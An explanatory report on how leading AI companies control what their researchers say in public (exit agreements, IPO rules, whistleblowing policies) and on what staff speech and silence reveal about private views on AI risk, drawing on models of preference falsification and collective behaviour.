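# AI companies' rules on staff speech, and what their researchers say in public about AI risk

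## How AI researchers speak in public, and who controls it

AI companies, or labs, are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that develop the most capable AI models. Their researchers see new models before the public does, and many write and speak publicly about how dangerous the technology is, how fast it is advancing and whether their employers are handling it well. Like other large employers, AI companies have communications policies, which are written or customary rules on what current staff may say outside the company and through which channels.

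By corporate standards, these researchers have a lot of freedom to speak publicly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes "largely freewheeling" policies that let top researchers celebrate results, attack rivals and comment on the AI race on X. Many of the companies began as research labs whose scientists prized openness. The best researchers also have leverage over their executives because they are very scarce, and pay packages for a few of them have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that internal debate is healthy but that the company's policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology.

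### The channels

A researcher can post on X in seconds without an editor, so an employer has little chance to act before publication and must usually respond afterwards. A striking post can be in the news the next morning, and the employer will probably notice it. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI until June 2025, described the company as highly secretive but said it follows X closely. According to Thubron's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*, he thought someone at OpenAI would probably read and consider any viral post about the company.

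Forums have smaller audiences and allow longer arguments. The main one is LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who work on AI safety debate. When the post *Safety researchers should take a public stance* called on lab staff to speak up for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), employees of several companies replied in the comments, giving conditions and degrees of confidence that would not fit in a headline. Employers can read forums too, but they have less reason to worry about a discussion that few outsiders follow.

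Podcasts reach more people, and companies control them more tightly. A Google DeepMind researcher in the same LessWrong discussion wrote that communications departments often require the right to edit an episode, and that giving interviews without permission is much more serious than writing a provocative post that goes viral. Conference talks fall in between. The date is fixed and there is usually a paper or slides, so the employer has time to review the content, but not the answers to audience questions.

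Employees normally need permission to give on-the-record press interviews. Employers have almost no control over anonymous interviews unless they find out who talked. Wright (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that a November 2026 Axios article about safety disputes inside the two companies drew on more than two dozen interviews with unnamed sources. Readers of such an article cannot tell how senior the speakers are or how the reporter chose them.

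An employer cannot edit an open letter, and usually an individual signer cannot either, so a signature shows agreement with wording that someone else wrote. Signing alongside many others gives some protection. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, for example, backed the Pacing the Frontier petition in 2026.

### Risk, timelines and strategy

Staff statements about the future of AI fall into three kinds. One kind concerns catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He was endorsing a warning from Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could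 kill all humans*.

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. An OpenAI employee commenting on LessWrong expected "powerful AI" to arrive first, then artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), then superintelligence, and only later a superintelligence able to threaten everyone's existence. The employee gave no dates for these stages, but thought the danger was "tiny" over the next few decades, mostly because of long timelines. The other reasons were that killing everyone is very hard, few would want to do it and many would try to prevent it.

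The remaining kind concerns employer strategy, such as racing to build a system first or lobbying for or against a law. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion, who works on making models more capable, thought this work was probably good on balance because Anthropic's influence is worth having. The employee still considered the resulting acceleration of AI a downside, and thought a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be substantially better than the present course.

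One post can contain all three. Hubinger's gave a probability and a period, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But an employer has a different stake in each. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An Anthropic researcher who gives a figure above 10% is therefore not contradicting the company, but one who publicly calls its strategy a mistake is. A short timeline can be awkward because outsiders may take it as a hint about models the company has not released.

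### The tools of control

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to disclose the employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the employer, even criticism that rests on public facts or is plainly opinion. The best-known example in the AI industry is the non-disparagement clause in the exit agreements that OpenAI once asked staff to sign.

Under a pre-approval rule, the employer must clear a post, talk or interview before the employee makes it public. Such a rule can affect which opinions employees express even if it doesn't forbid any, because whoever grants permission can refuse it, ask for changes or pass over the employee the next time a journalist calls.

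Many researchers add a personal-capacity notice, a line stating that they do not speak for their employer, so that readers do not take their statements as company policy. The notice does not release them from confidentiality agreements, and it only partly reassures communications staff, since a newspaper can still put the company's name in the headline.

Informal pressure can lead researchers to self-censor, withholding or softening a view out of fear of the consequences, even without an order. The Google DeepMind researcher on LessWrong expected that a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce the researcher's influence inside the company. The Anthropic employee reported suffering little socially for voicing radical views internally, but did not expect the same at other labs. On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic's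 IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that the listing would make many of the staff millionaires or even billionaires. People who own shares in their employer have a financial reason to be careful about what they say, whether or not anyone has asked them to be.

### Secrets and opinions

Most disputes about these rules concern the difference between disclosing a secret and stating an opinion. An employee who says "Our unreleased model did this in a test last week" discloses information that belongs to the company, while one who says "I think there is a one in ten chance that this technology kills everyone" only states an opinion. Few people object to a rule against disclosing secrets, but a rule against stating opinions is much harder to defend, and companies generally describe their restrictions as protecting information.

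Researchers' opinions often rest on information they may not reveal. Under a confidentiality agreement, they can publish a conclusion but must withhold the confidential evidence for it, which can weaken a warning. Samuel Marks, who leads work on the oversight of advanced AI at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that human extinction or a similarly bad outcome could come within the next few years. Axios argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models, but also said that such vague warnings are impossible to check.

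The line is also hard to see from outside when a company punishes someone. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. It told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Curi presented the dismissals as a sign of how much dissent OpenAI would tolerate, whereas the company's statement concerned only the handling of information. Both accounts fit the bare facts, and colleagues who cannot tell which is right may become more cautious about sharing their opinions either way.

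### Why companies restrict staff speech

The most obvious reason to control what researchers say is to protect trade secrets. A training method or a result from an unreleased model can be very valuable to a competitor, and a researcher can reveal it in one careless sentence. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted significant control over what independent testers of their models could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Staff generally know far more than outside testers, so the worry applies even more to them.

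Securities law gives a company another reason to control what its staff say when it prepares to sell shares to the public. Section 5 of the US Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer such shares before it has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Making an offer too early is called "gun-jumping", and the SEC interprets "offer" broadly. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *Communications during the IPO Process Best Practices and Pitfalls* (2025) warns that even statements about the growth of the company or its industry may count as improperly preparing the market.

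Another law firm's guide, Ropes & Gray's *Communications during an IPO*, covers "management and other employees". It also extends the restrictions to board members and large investors, because the regulator may attribute their statements to the company. The restrictions are usually thought to begin when the company decides to go ahead with a listing. Federal securities laws don't define the term "quiet period", but the SEC's glossary entry *Quiet Period* uses it for a period lasting at least from the filing of the registration statement until SEC staff declare it effective. The limits are strictest before the public filing and loosen after it, according to *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a post on the blog Financial Samurai by an investor with a stake in Anthropic.

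This became a practical matter for the two leading companies in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It gave no price or number of shares, and stated that the notice was not an offer to sell securities. OpenAI announced the same step a week later, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. A researcher's forecast that AI will soon do most office work is close to a statement about the industry's growth, so a cautious company lawyer would have grounds to discourage it.

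But the law did not stop staff from talking about danger. Hubinger and Marks posted their warnings in September, after Anthropic's draft filing and before it made its prospectus public on 26 October. Nobody prevented them, perhaps because a prediction of human extinction seems unlikely to help sell shares. But Axios mentions some critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours them. A company preparing a listing must also tell investors about the risks to its business. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that there is concern about existential risk "within our organization". Lawyers draft such passages to cover every eventuality, so the sentence confirms that some staff are worried, but readers can't tell from it how many are, or how badly.

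Finally, companies want to give the press and governments a consistent message. The Google DeepMind researcher on LessWrong supposed that large companies let only those staff talk to journalists whom they trust not to say something that ends up in a hostile headline, and regarded this as normal corporate behaviour. Public disagreement can also hurt a company politically. Curi reports that policymakers in Washington have complained that AI companies oppose regulation at one moment and support it at another. A source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a force in policy, but a White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

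### Why outsiders object

These reasons would also apply to a maker of phones or medicines. People outside the AI companies object more strongly in the case of AI because they use what insiders say as evidence about how dangerous the technology is. Legislators cannot inspect an unreleased model, and few could evaluate one if they were able to. Axios published the Anthropic researchers' warnings with a note that members of Congress and officials in the relevant federal agencies needed to know about them.

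Researchers' silence can also influence policy. Under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a commenter who had written a book arguing for a global halt to the race to superintelligence said that policymakers are unsure whether the danger is real, partly because people at the labs so rarely say that the world would be better off if everyone stopped. The commenter said several elected officials had reacted this way. The Google DeepMind researcher was sceptical, because famous scientists had already given such warnings. The researcher also doubted that even 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would publicly call for a halt, in part because many safety researchers sincerely disagree with the idea. The commenter replied that a dozen respected people at one lab could be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say.

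The evidence about the officials is second-hand and comes from a campaigner, so it cannot show how common the reaction is. But the sceptical reply shows a problem with treating staff statements as evidence. A researcher who never calls for a halt may be afraid to, may have agreed not to, or may think a halt is a bad idea, and the public record looks the same in each case. This raises the questions of what contracts, company policies, the law and custom allow serving staff to say, and how much their statements under those constraints reveal about their private beliefs.

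## What speech and silence can reveal about private views

Outsiders can read an opinion from inside an AI company only if someone there holds it, is willing to state it and has permission to do so. Each of these conditions can make the opinions that reach the public differ from those inside the company, and they may not all skew them in the same direction.

### Belief, willingness and permission

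Even a complete record of what AI company staff believe would not show what AI experts in general believe, because people's views affect where they work. Someone who thinks that building advanced AI is indefensible probably won't take a job at an AI company, and someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary probably won't join a safety team. Working in a group can also change what its members believe. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of research on how groups misjudge their own opinions, describes people who go along with a view because they wrongly think most others hold it, and who eventually come to believe it themselves. What they say then matches what they think, although social pressure produced both.

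People's willingness to speak depends on what they expect to gain and lose by it. In *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, the economist Glenn Loury (2026) treats self-censorship as a sensible response to incentives. A speaker weighs the chance of persuading the audience against the damage to their own reputation if the audience takes them for the wrong kind of person. An AI researcher's colleagues, managers and future employers may all read the same post, and on Loury's account the risk depends on the harshest of them. When many people make this calculation, public debate comes to reflect how risky it is to voice each belief rather than how many people hold it. Silence then "loses its meaning" as a sign of agreement and shows only that people are being cautious.

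Loury's lecture is theoretical, but its basic claim has experimental support. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, found that college students reported different views on sensitive social and political questions in public than in private. Their public statements were 30 to 50 percent less informative than their private ones, according to Orlando, in *Political opinions under pressure*. The students worried about how they would look, but an employee may also worry about their salary, so the effect may be quite different in size at a company.

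*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why AI company staff might withhold or alter what they tell outside reviewers. Staff may fear retaliation, think that speaking up will change nothing, or want to protect their pay. Everyone who works at the company gains when its value rises, which can encourage a shared "code of silence". The list draws on research about other workplaces, so it doesn't measure how often AI staff hold back.

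People with strong opinions also tend to be the most willing to speak. In *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in which some participants chose whether to review their employer and others were required to. The voluntary reviews were distributed differently from the forced ones, and fairly high payments or an appeal to helping others narrowed the difference. According to the journal version, *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, people with extreme opinions are keener to share them. Outsiders may therefore hear from the most alarmed and the most enthusiastic researchers, but very little from those in between.

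The best evidence on the effect of permission to speak comes from changes in the law. In *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied reviews on the employer-rating site Glassdoor after California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using nondisclosure agreements to hide illegal conduct at work. The average rating fell by about 6 percent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros". Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that business press coverage of affected firms also increased and became more negative after such laws.

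These laws concerned misconduct, not opinions about the future of a technology, so the percentages don't apply to AI companies. But they suggest that legal restrictions mostly remove criticism and have little effect on praise. Reviewers also became less likely to hide their identities after the law changed, presumably because they were less afraid. A written rule can therefore make people less willing to speak, as well as limit what they are allowed to say.

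### Preference falsification

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference as the one they convey to others. The economist Timur Kuran called it preference falsification when someone conveys a public preference that differs from their private one, for example by praising a plan they privately think is wrong. This is more active than self-censorship, in which a person keeps quiet about a doubt.

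Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. His model puts political positions on a scale from 0, the government's position, to 1, the opposition's. A person with private preference *x* chooses the public preference *y* that gives the highest value of

V = R(*y*) + N(1 − |*x* − *y*|).

R is the reputational reward, which grows with the share of people who publicly support the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when *y* equals *x* and shrinks as the two move apart. The model leaves out any benefit from changing the government, because one person's declaration has almost no effect on whether it changes.

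As a simple invented example, suppose both rewards rise one for one, and let S be the share of people expected to side with the opposition. Siding with the opposition is then worth S + *x*, and siding with the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − *x*), so a person backs the opposition when S + *x* is greater than 1. Someone at 0.9 does so if they expect more than 10% of people to do the same, and someone at 0.6 if they expect more than 40%. If both expect 5%, both publicly support a government they would vote against in secret. The distortion can also favor the opposition. Someone at 0.3, who privately prefers the government, sides with the opposition if they expect 80% of people to do so.

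Kuran's main case was Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, the opposition's leader, declared in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest.

Kuran's model only partly fits an AI company. Kuran assumed, for simplicity, that everyone does best by backing one side or the other, but researchers often hedge. According to *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, people who try to signal disapproval without making trouble tend to overestimate how clearly they have done it. A researcher might therefore believe that a carefully qualified post has warned the public, when most readers noticed nothing alarming in it. Kuran's theory is also about preferences, such as wanting a halt to AI development, while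 an estimate of the probability of extinction is a belief. But the same pressures can affect stated beliefs, since anyone who pretends to favour a plan needs to give reasons for it.

### Pluralistic ignorance

In Kuran's model, people act on how much support they expect, and they can misjudge it. Pluralistic ignorance is a mistaken belief, shared by members of a group, about what the group thinks. In its best-known form, many people privately agree, but each thinks they are alone. The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport described an early example in 1931. In a survey, most white members of college fraternities said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. They believed that most other members did object, and they consistently voted to keep minorities out.

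People can misjudge a group's views partly because they judge the group by its most visible members. A study at Vassar College, then known for its liberal ethos, found that students overestimated how liberal their fellow students were because the most liberal people on campus were also the most vocal. New employees and journalists could make the same mistake if they infer what everyone at a lab thinks from its best-known posters.

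Pluralistic ignorance can also arise in a small group whose members all see each other. Witnesses to an emergency often try to look calm while they work out what to do. Each knows that their own calm is an act but takes everyone else's as real, so they all conclude that nothing is wrong. Talking to more colleagues will correct an impression based on a few outspoken ones, but it won't help if the other colleagues are also hiding their doubts.

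People sometimes overestimate others' support for a norm and sometimes underestimate it. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* compared the views of 4,609 workers on five workplace norms with what they thought most employees believed. The workers overestimated others' support for four of the norms and underestimated it for the fifth, disclosing where one had been on holiday. Most of the gaps were small, and the largest was about half a point on a four-point scale.

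When people stay quiet because they wrongly think they are alone in a view, telling them how many others share it can make them more willing to act on it. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that the vast majority of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but greatly underestimated how many similar men agreed. Men who learned the true figure became more willing to help their wives look for work, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

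The result was weaker for climate change. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries and found that they underestimated how common the belief in human-caused climate change was. Learning the true figure made believers only slightly more willing to voice their opinion, and the effect may have been zero. Perhaps many of them had other reasons for keeping quiet. AI researchers may well have other reasons too, because learning that half their team shares a worry doesn't change their contract or their manager.

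### Thresholds

Speaking usually becomes safer as more people do it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else. This brings in the person with a threshold of 1, those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

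If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot ends with one participant because nobody is willing to be the second rioter after the first window breaks. A newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

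F(*r*) is the proportion of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If a proportion *r* has joined so far, the proportion in the next period is F(*r*), and the process stops when F(*r*) = *r*. Macy and Evtushenko note in a later revision of the theory that Granovetter moved attention from a group's average level of interest to how that interest is distributed.

In an AI company, the number of people who speak out is therefore a poor measure of how many are worried. A lone critic may have 50 colleagues who would have spoken out if a second person had. A sudden wave of posts may come without any change of opinion, because someone has made it less risky for the next person to speak. Thresholds also depend on job security. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before joining than tenured teachers would, and a researcher who could easily find another job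 probably needs fewer colleagues to speak first than one who could not. Even when many people speak out, an employer may still single out one of them.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the effect of unequal willingness to speak. A company has 200 staff, and 80 of them (40%) are worried about AI. The worried staff are less likely to speak than the others in one case, and more likely in a second.

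| | Worried staff who speak | Other staff who speak | Worried share of speakers | Worried share of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried staff hold back | 8 of 80 (10%) | 36 of 120 (30%) | 8 of 44 (18%) | 72 of 156 (46%) |
| Worried staff speak more | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 32 of 44 (73%) | 48 of 156 (31%) |

The staff and their opinions are the same in both cases, and 44 employees speak each time. An outsider who treats the speakers as a fair sample would conclude in one case that fewer than one in five staff are worried, and in the other that nearly three in four are.

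The error comes from the ratio of the worried group's speaking rate to the other group's. The odds that a speaker is worried equal the odds for the whole staff multiplied by that ratio. The staff odds are 80 to 120, or 2 to 3. When worried staff hold back, the ratio is 10% to 30%, or one third, so the odds for speakers are 2 to 9, and about 18% of speakers are worried. The share among speakers would match the true 40% only if both groups spoke at the same rate.

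Silence is much weaker evidence. The worried share of the silent stays fairly close to 40% in both cases, and closer still as speech becomes rarer. If 1% of the worried and 3% of the others spoke, the expected worried share would still be 18% among the speakers but almost exactly 40% among the silent. So when few people speak, an outsider can infer almost nothing about a researcher's views from that researcher's silence.

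Silence is informative, however, when nearly everyone speaks. Suppose that 95% of the unworried staff and 60% of the worried staff sign a statement praising the company's strategy. Of the 38 people who don't sign, 32 (84%) are worried.

An outsider who doesn't know how likely worried and unworried staff are to speak can infer little about the staff's views from public statements. If 8 of 44 speakers are worried and the other 156 people are silent, the true number of worried staff could be anything from 8 to 164. Fear of the employer may keep worried people quiet, but they may also feel a stronger duty to speak, or have friends who admire them for speaking. Determining whether public statements overstate or understate worry therefore requires evidence, such as a comparison of what the same people say in public and in private, answers from people who did not choose whether to respond, or a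 comparison of statements before and after a change in the rules.

### When a statement is strong evidence

A statement is evidence of what someone privately believes to the extent that a person who believes it is more likely to make it than a person who doesn't. Praise for an employer is weak evidence, since employees have reason to offer it whether or not they believe it.

A statement is better evidence of a private view when the speaker risks or loses something by making it. After the Shah fell, some of his supporters stayed loyal at great risk. Kuran's explanation is that those who preferred him most strongly found it hardest to pretend otherwise. Few people would take such a risk for a view they did not hold. But because these supporters felt so strongly, they are a poor guide to what the Shah's other supporters thought. Likewise, a researcher who gives up a job to make a warning may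 be far more worried than the average colleague. A statement is also weaker evidence if the speaker gains from it. A post that annoys a manager may win admiration and attention elsewhere, and extreme positions attract the most attention online.

A statement against the speaker's interest is strong evidence of what they believe, but it can be hard to tell what their interest is. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to play down the dangers, but warning that AI is enormously powerful can also advertise the product. A safety researcher who describes a grave danger is also making a case for safety research. If the same shareholder admitted that the next model was late and disappointing, that would be easier to interpret, because it is hard to see what they would gain from saying so.

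People also have less reason to pretend when no audience can punish them. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys and reporting systems, and private interviews in which staff can trust that nobody will identify them. But anonymity also removes the penalty for exaggerating, and people still choose whether to answer. Readers may also discount anonymous statements. The Upjohn Institute notes that job seekers find less anonymous reviews more credible. Even in private conversation, people may want to match the opinions of friends and close colleagues.

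A statement that passes any of these tests is more likely to be sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told his closest associates that the Shah would survive. He probably meant it, since he had little obvious reason to feign doubt in front of them, but the Shah went into exile the following January.

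## Written rules: contracts, company policies and the law

Outsiders can't fully interpret an employee's silence without knowing what the employee has signed, and AI companies publish few of the documents that control staff speech. The wording of OpenAI's old exit agreements leaked, and the company has since published its policy on raising concerns. Outsiders know about other companies' rules mostly from codes of conduct, press reports and answers to a questionnaire.

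### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published agreements that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign. The company had used such agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that quotes the leaked text. People who signed promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and accepted liability for all the damages OpenAI might suffer if they broke these promises.

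OpenAI threatened to take back vested equity (shares that staff had already earned), often worth millions of dollars, from people who refused to sign, or to stop them from selling it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. But a former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit, wrote under the LessWrong post that they had no equity to lose.

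Under the secrecy clause, former employees who had promised not to criticise OpenAI could not reveal the promise, which made their silence especially misleading. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but the figure is rough because several people on the original list replied that they never had. Some people on the list had moved to government AI safety institutes or to organisations that test AI models.

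Readers of the agreement disagreed about how much it forbade. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that one clause only stopped people from taking OpenAI's business relationships with them, and did not forbid everything that might harm its business. Another former employee, who later joined METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assumed when signing that OpenAI could not sue over true or reasonable criticism. Later legal advice suggested that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. This person did not recall worrying about financial penalties, but wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would trust them with confidential information.

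The same person thought confidentiality agreements held back more criticism than non-disparagement clauses did, because confidentiality agreements cover anything someone saw at work. If so, a company that drops its non-disparagement clauses removes only the smaller restriction.

The exit agreements applied to people who were leaving, and many current employees did not know about them, so the agreements explain little of why employees stayed silent before May 2024. But they discouraged public criticism from people who had recent inside knowledge and no longer had a manager to please.

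### The withdrawal and the complaint to the SEC

After Piper's article, OpenAI emailed former employees about the agreements. In some emails it said that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In others it released the recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. One person who received the narrower release noticed that they could now criticise OpenAI but still had a duty not to reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI let them mention it when they asked. Others may have said nothing because of the same duty.

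OpenAI told a group of senators on 31 July 2024 that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, according to Senator Warren's office (2024). In a survey published in November 2025, it said it had no non-disparagement clauses except where it and an individual had agreed not to criticise each other, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It added that its confidentiality clauses could affect "some forms of public disclosure".

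By then the agreements had also led to a complaint to the SEC, the US securities regulator. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the regulator about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company of breaking this rule in four ways:

- its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC;
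- staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law;
- staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators. The complaint concerned only access to the authorities, so even if every allegation was true, the rule would not have given anyone a right to criticise OpenAI on X.

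OpenAI's new employee handbook allowed staff to make reports to any government agency, but an individual's contract might still forbid them. Warren's office wrote to ask the company which document would prevail. An employee whose contract forbids what the handbook allows may well keep quiet.

### Non-disparagement terms at Anthropic and Meta

In a July 2024 statement, an Anthropic co-founder said the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The co-founder said Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed them was free to say so, according to the statement, and the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic.

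Anthropic's promise did not release former employees completely. They could rely on it if they called a new model unsafe, but could be less sure of it if they criticised the company's lobbying or pay. Anthropic also said it would keep honouring its own obligations, such as those under mutual agreements.

Meta has enforced such a term by obtaining an order that prevents Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from disparaging the company. A British member of parliament said that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that grades AI companies on safety. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it. Her case did not concern AI risk, but it shows Meta's AI researchers what might happen if they broke a similar promise. The Future of Life Institute also notes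 that the US labour board ruled some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal because they were too broad.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. Transformer had criticised an earlier version, public since October 2024, as too general and with too few specific guarantees. The revised policy is the most detailed public account of how a leading AI company expects its staff to disagree with it.

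The policy covers misconduct and "AI safety concerns", which OpenAI (2026) defines as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff do not need to show that the company has broken a law. OpenAI expects them to raise concerns first in ordinary discussion during research, product development and launches. If this fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance staff then consult experts and may take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. They may also conclude that the right people have already considered the question, and OpenAI warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's "complete satisfaction".

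OpenAI's policy protects reports to outside authorities. Staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not tell the company first. The examples include the SEC, the labour board, Congress and the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline, but not journalists, outside safety organisations or the public. The policy's list of misconduct includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks".

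The policy contains no rules on social media posts, conference talks, podcasts or interviews, and does not mention opinions that reveal no secret. It refers readers to OpenAI's employee handbooks and "Behavior Spec" on expected conduct. Any rules about public speech are presumably in those documents or in other internal policies. A researcher who posted criticism could argue that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate against people who raise concerns applies to them, but OpenAI asks staff to use the channels it lists, which do not include public posts.

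OpenAI's summary of the policy distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The policy neither permits nor forbids opinions and criticism based on public facts. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which the policy also leaves open.

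The Future of Life Institute asked in a survey whether each company explicitly protected disclosures to outside parties such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the option for full protection, but the note it added mentioned only government agencies. The policy it published two months later matches the note, so a reader who saw only the chosen option would have thought that OpenAI staff could talk to the press more safely than the policy allows.

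### What the other companies publish

Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments for increasingly capable models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, says the reporting policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic deals with other misconduct and breaches of law under policies that were not yet public.

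Google told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was public, and pointed to its Code of Conduct. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) still records no public policy at Google DeepMind, although the code gives channels for complaints and promises no retaliation. The code also tells staff not to reveal confidential information in outside communications, including social media posts and comments to the press, and not to give the impression that they speak for Google unless it has authorised them. Staff should also check with their manager and the communications department before accepting a speaking engagement on Google's behalf.

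On its face, Google's code of conduct lets staff express personal opinions that don't reveal confidential information. It doesn't specify who decides whether a researcher with "Google DeepMind" in their profile has given the impression of speaking for the company, or whether an opinion about the company's models reveals something confidential.

Meta also has a public code of conduct with reporting channels. The code mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy. xAI's policy is also private, but the company has said that employees can report "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. The policy described in its survey answers is narrower than its competitors' and protects employees only when they raise concerns about breaches of law and, outside the company, only when they report to a regulator.

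One survey question was whether a company's policy covered misleading communications about AI capabilities, or differences between the company's public claims and its internal practices. Anthropic and Google said that theirs did. OpenAI did not select that option, although it selected the options for safety concerns and pressure to suppress them. These are the companies' own descriptions, which outsiders cannot check because they cannot read the policies.

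Full rules on staff posts, talks and interviews do not appear to be public at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former insiders interviewed did not know or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One anonymous respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about it. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowers' charity may trust their employer less than most staff do.

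The Information reported that when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI, Anthropic and others had also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

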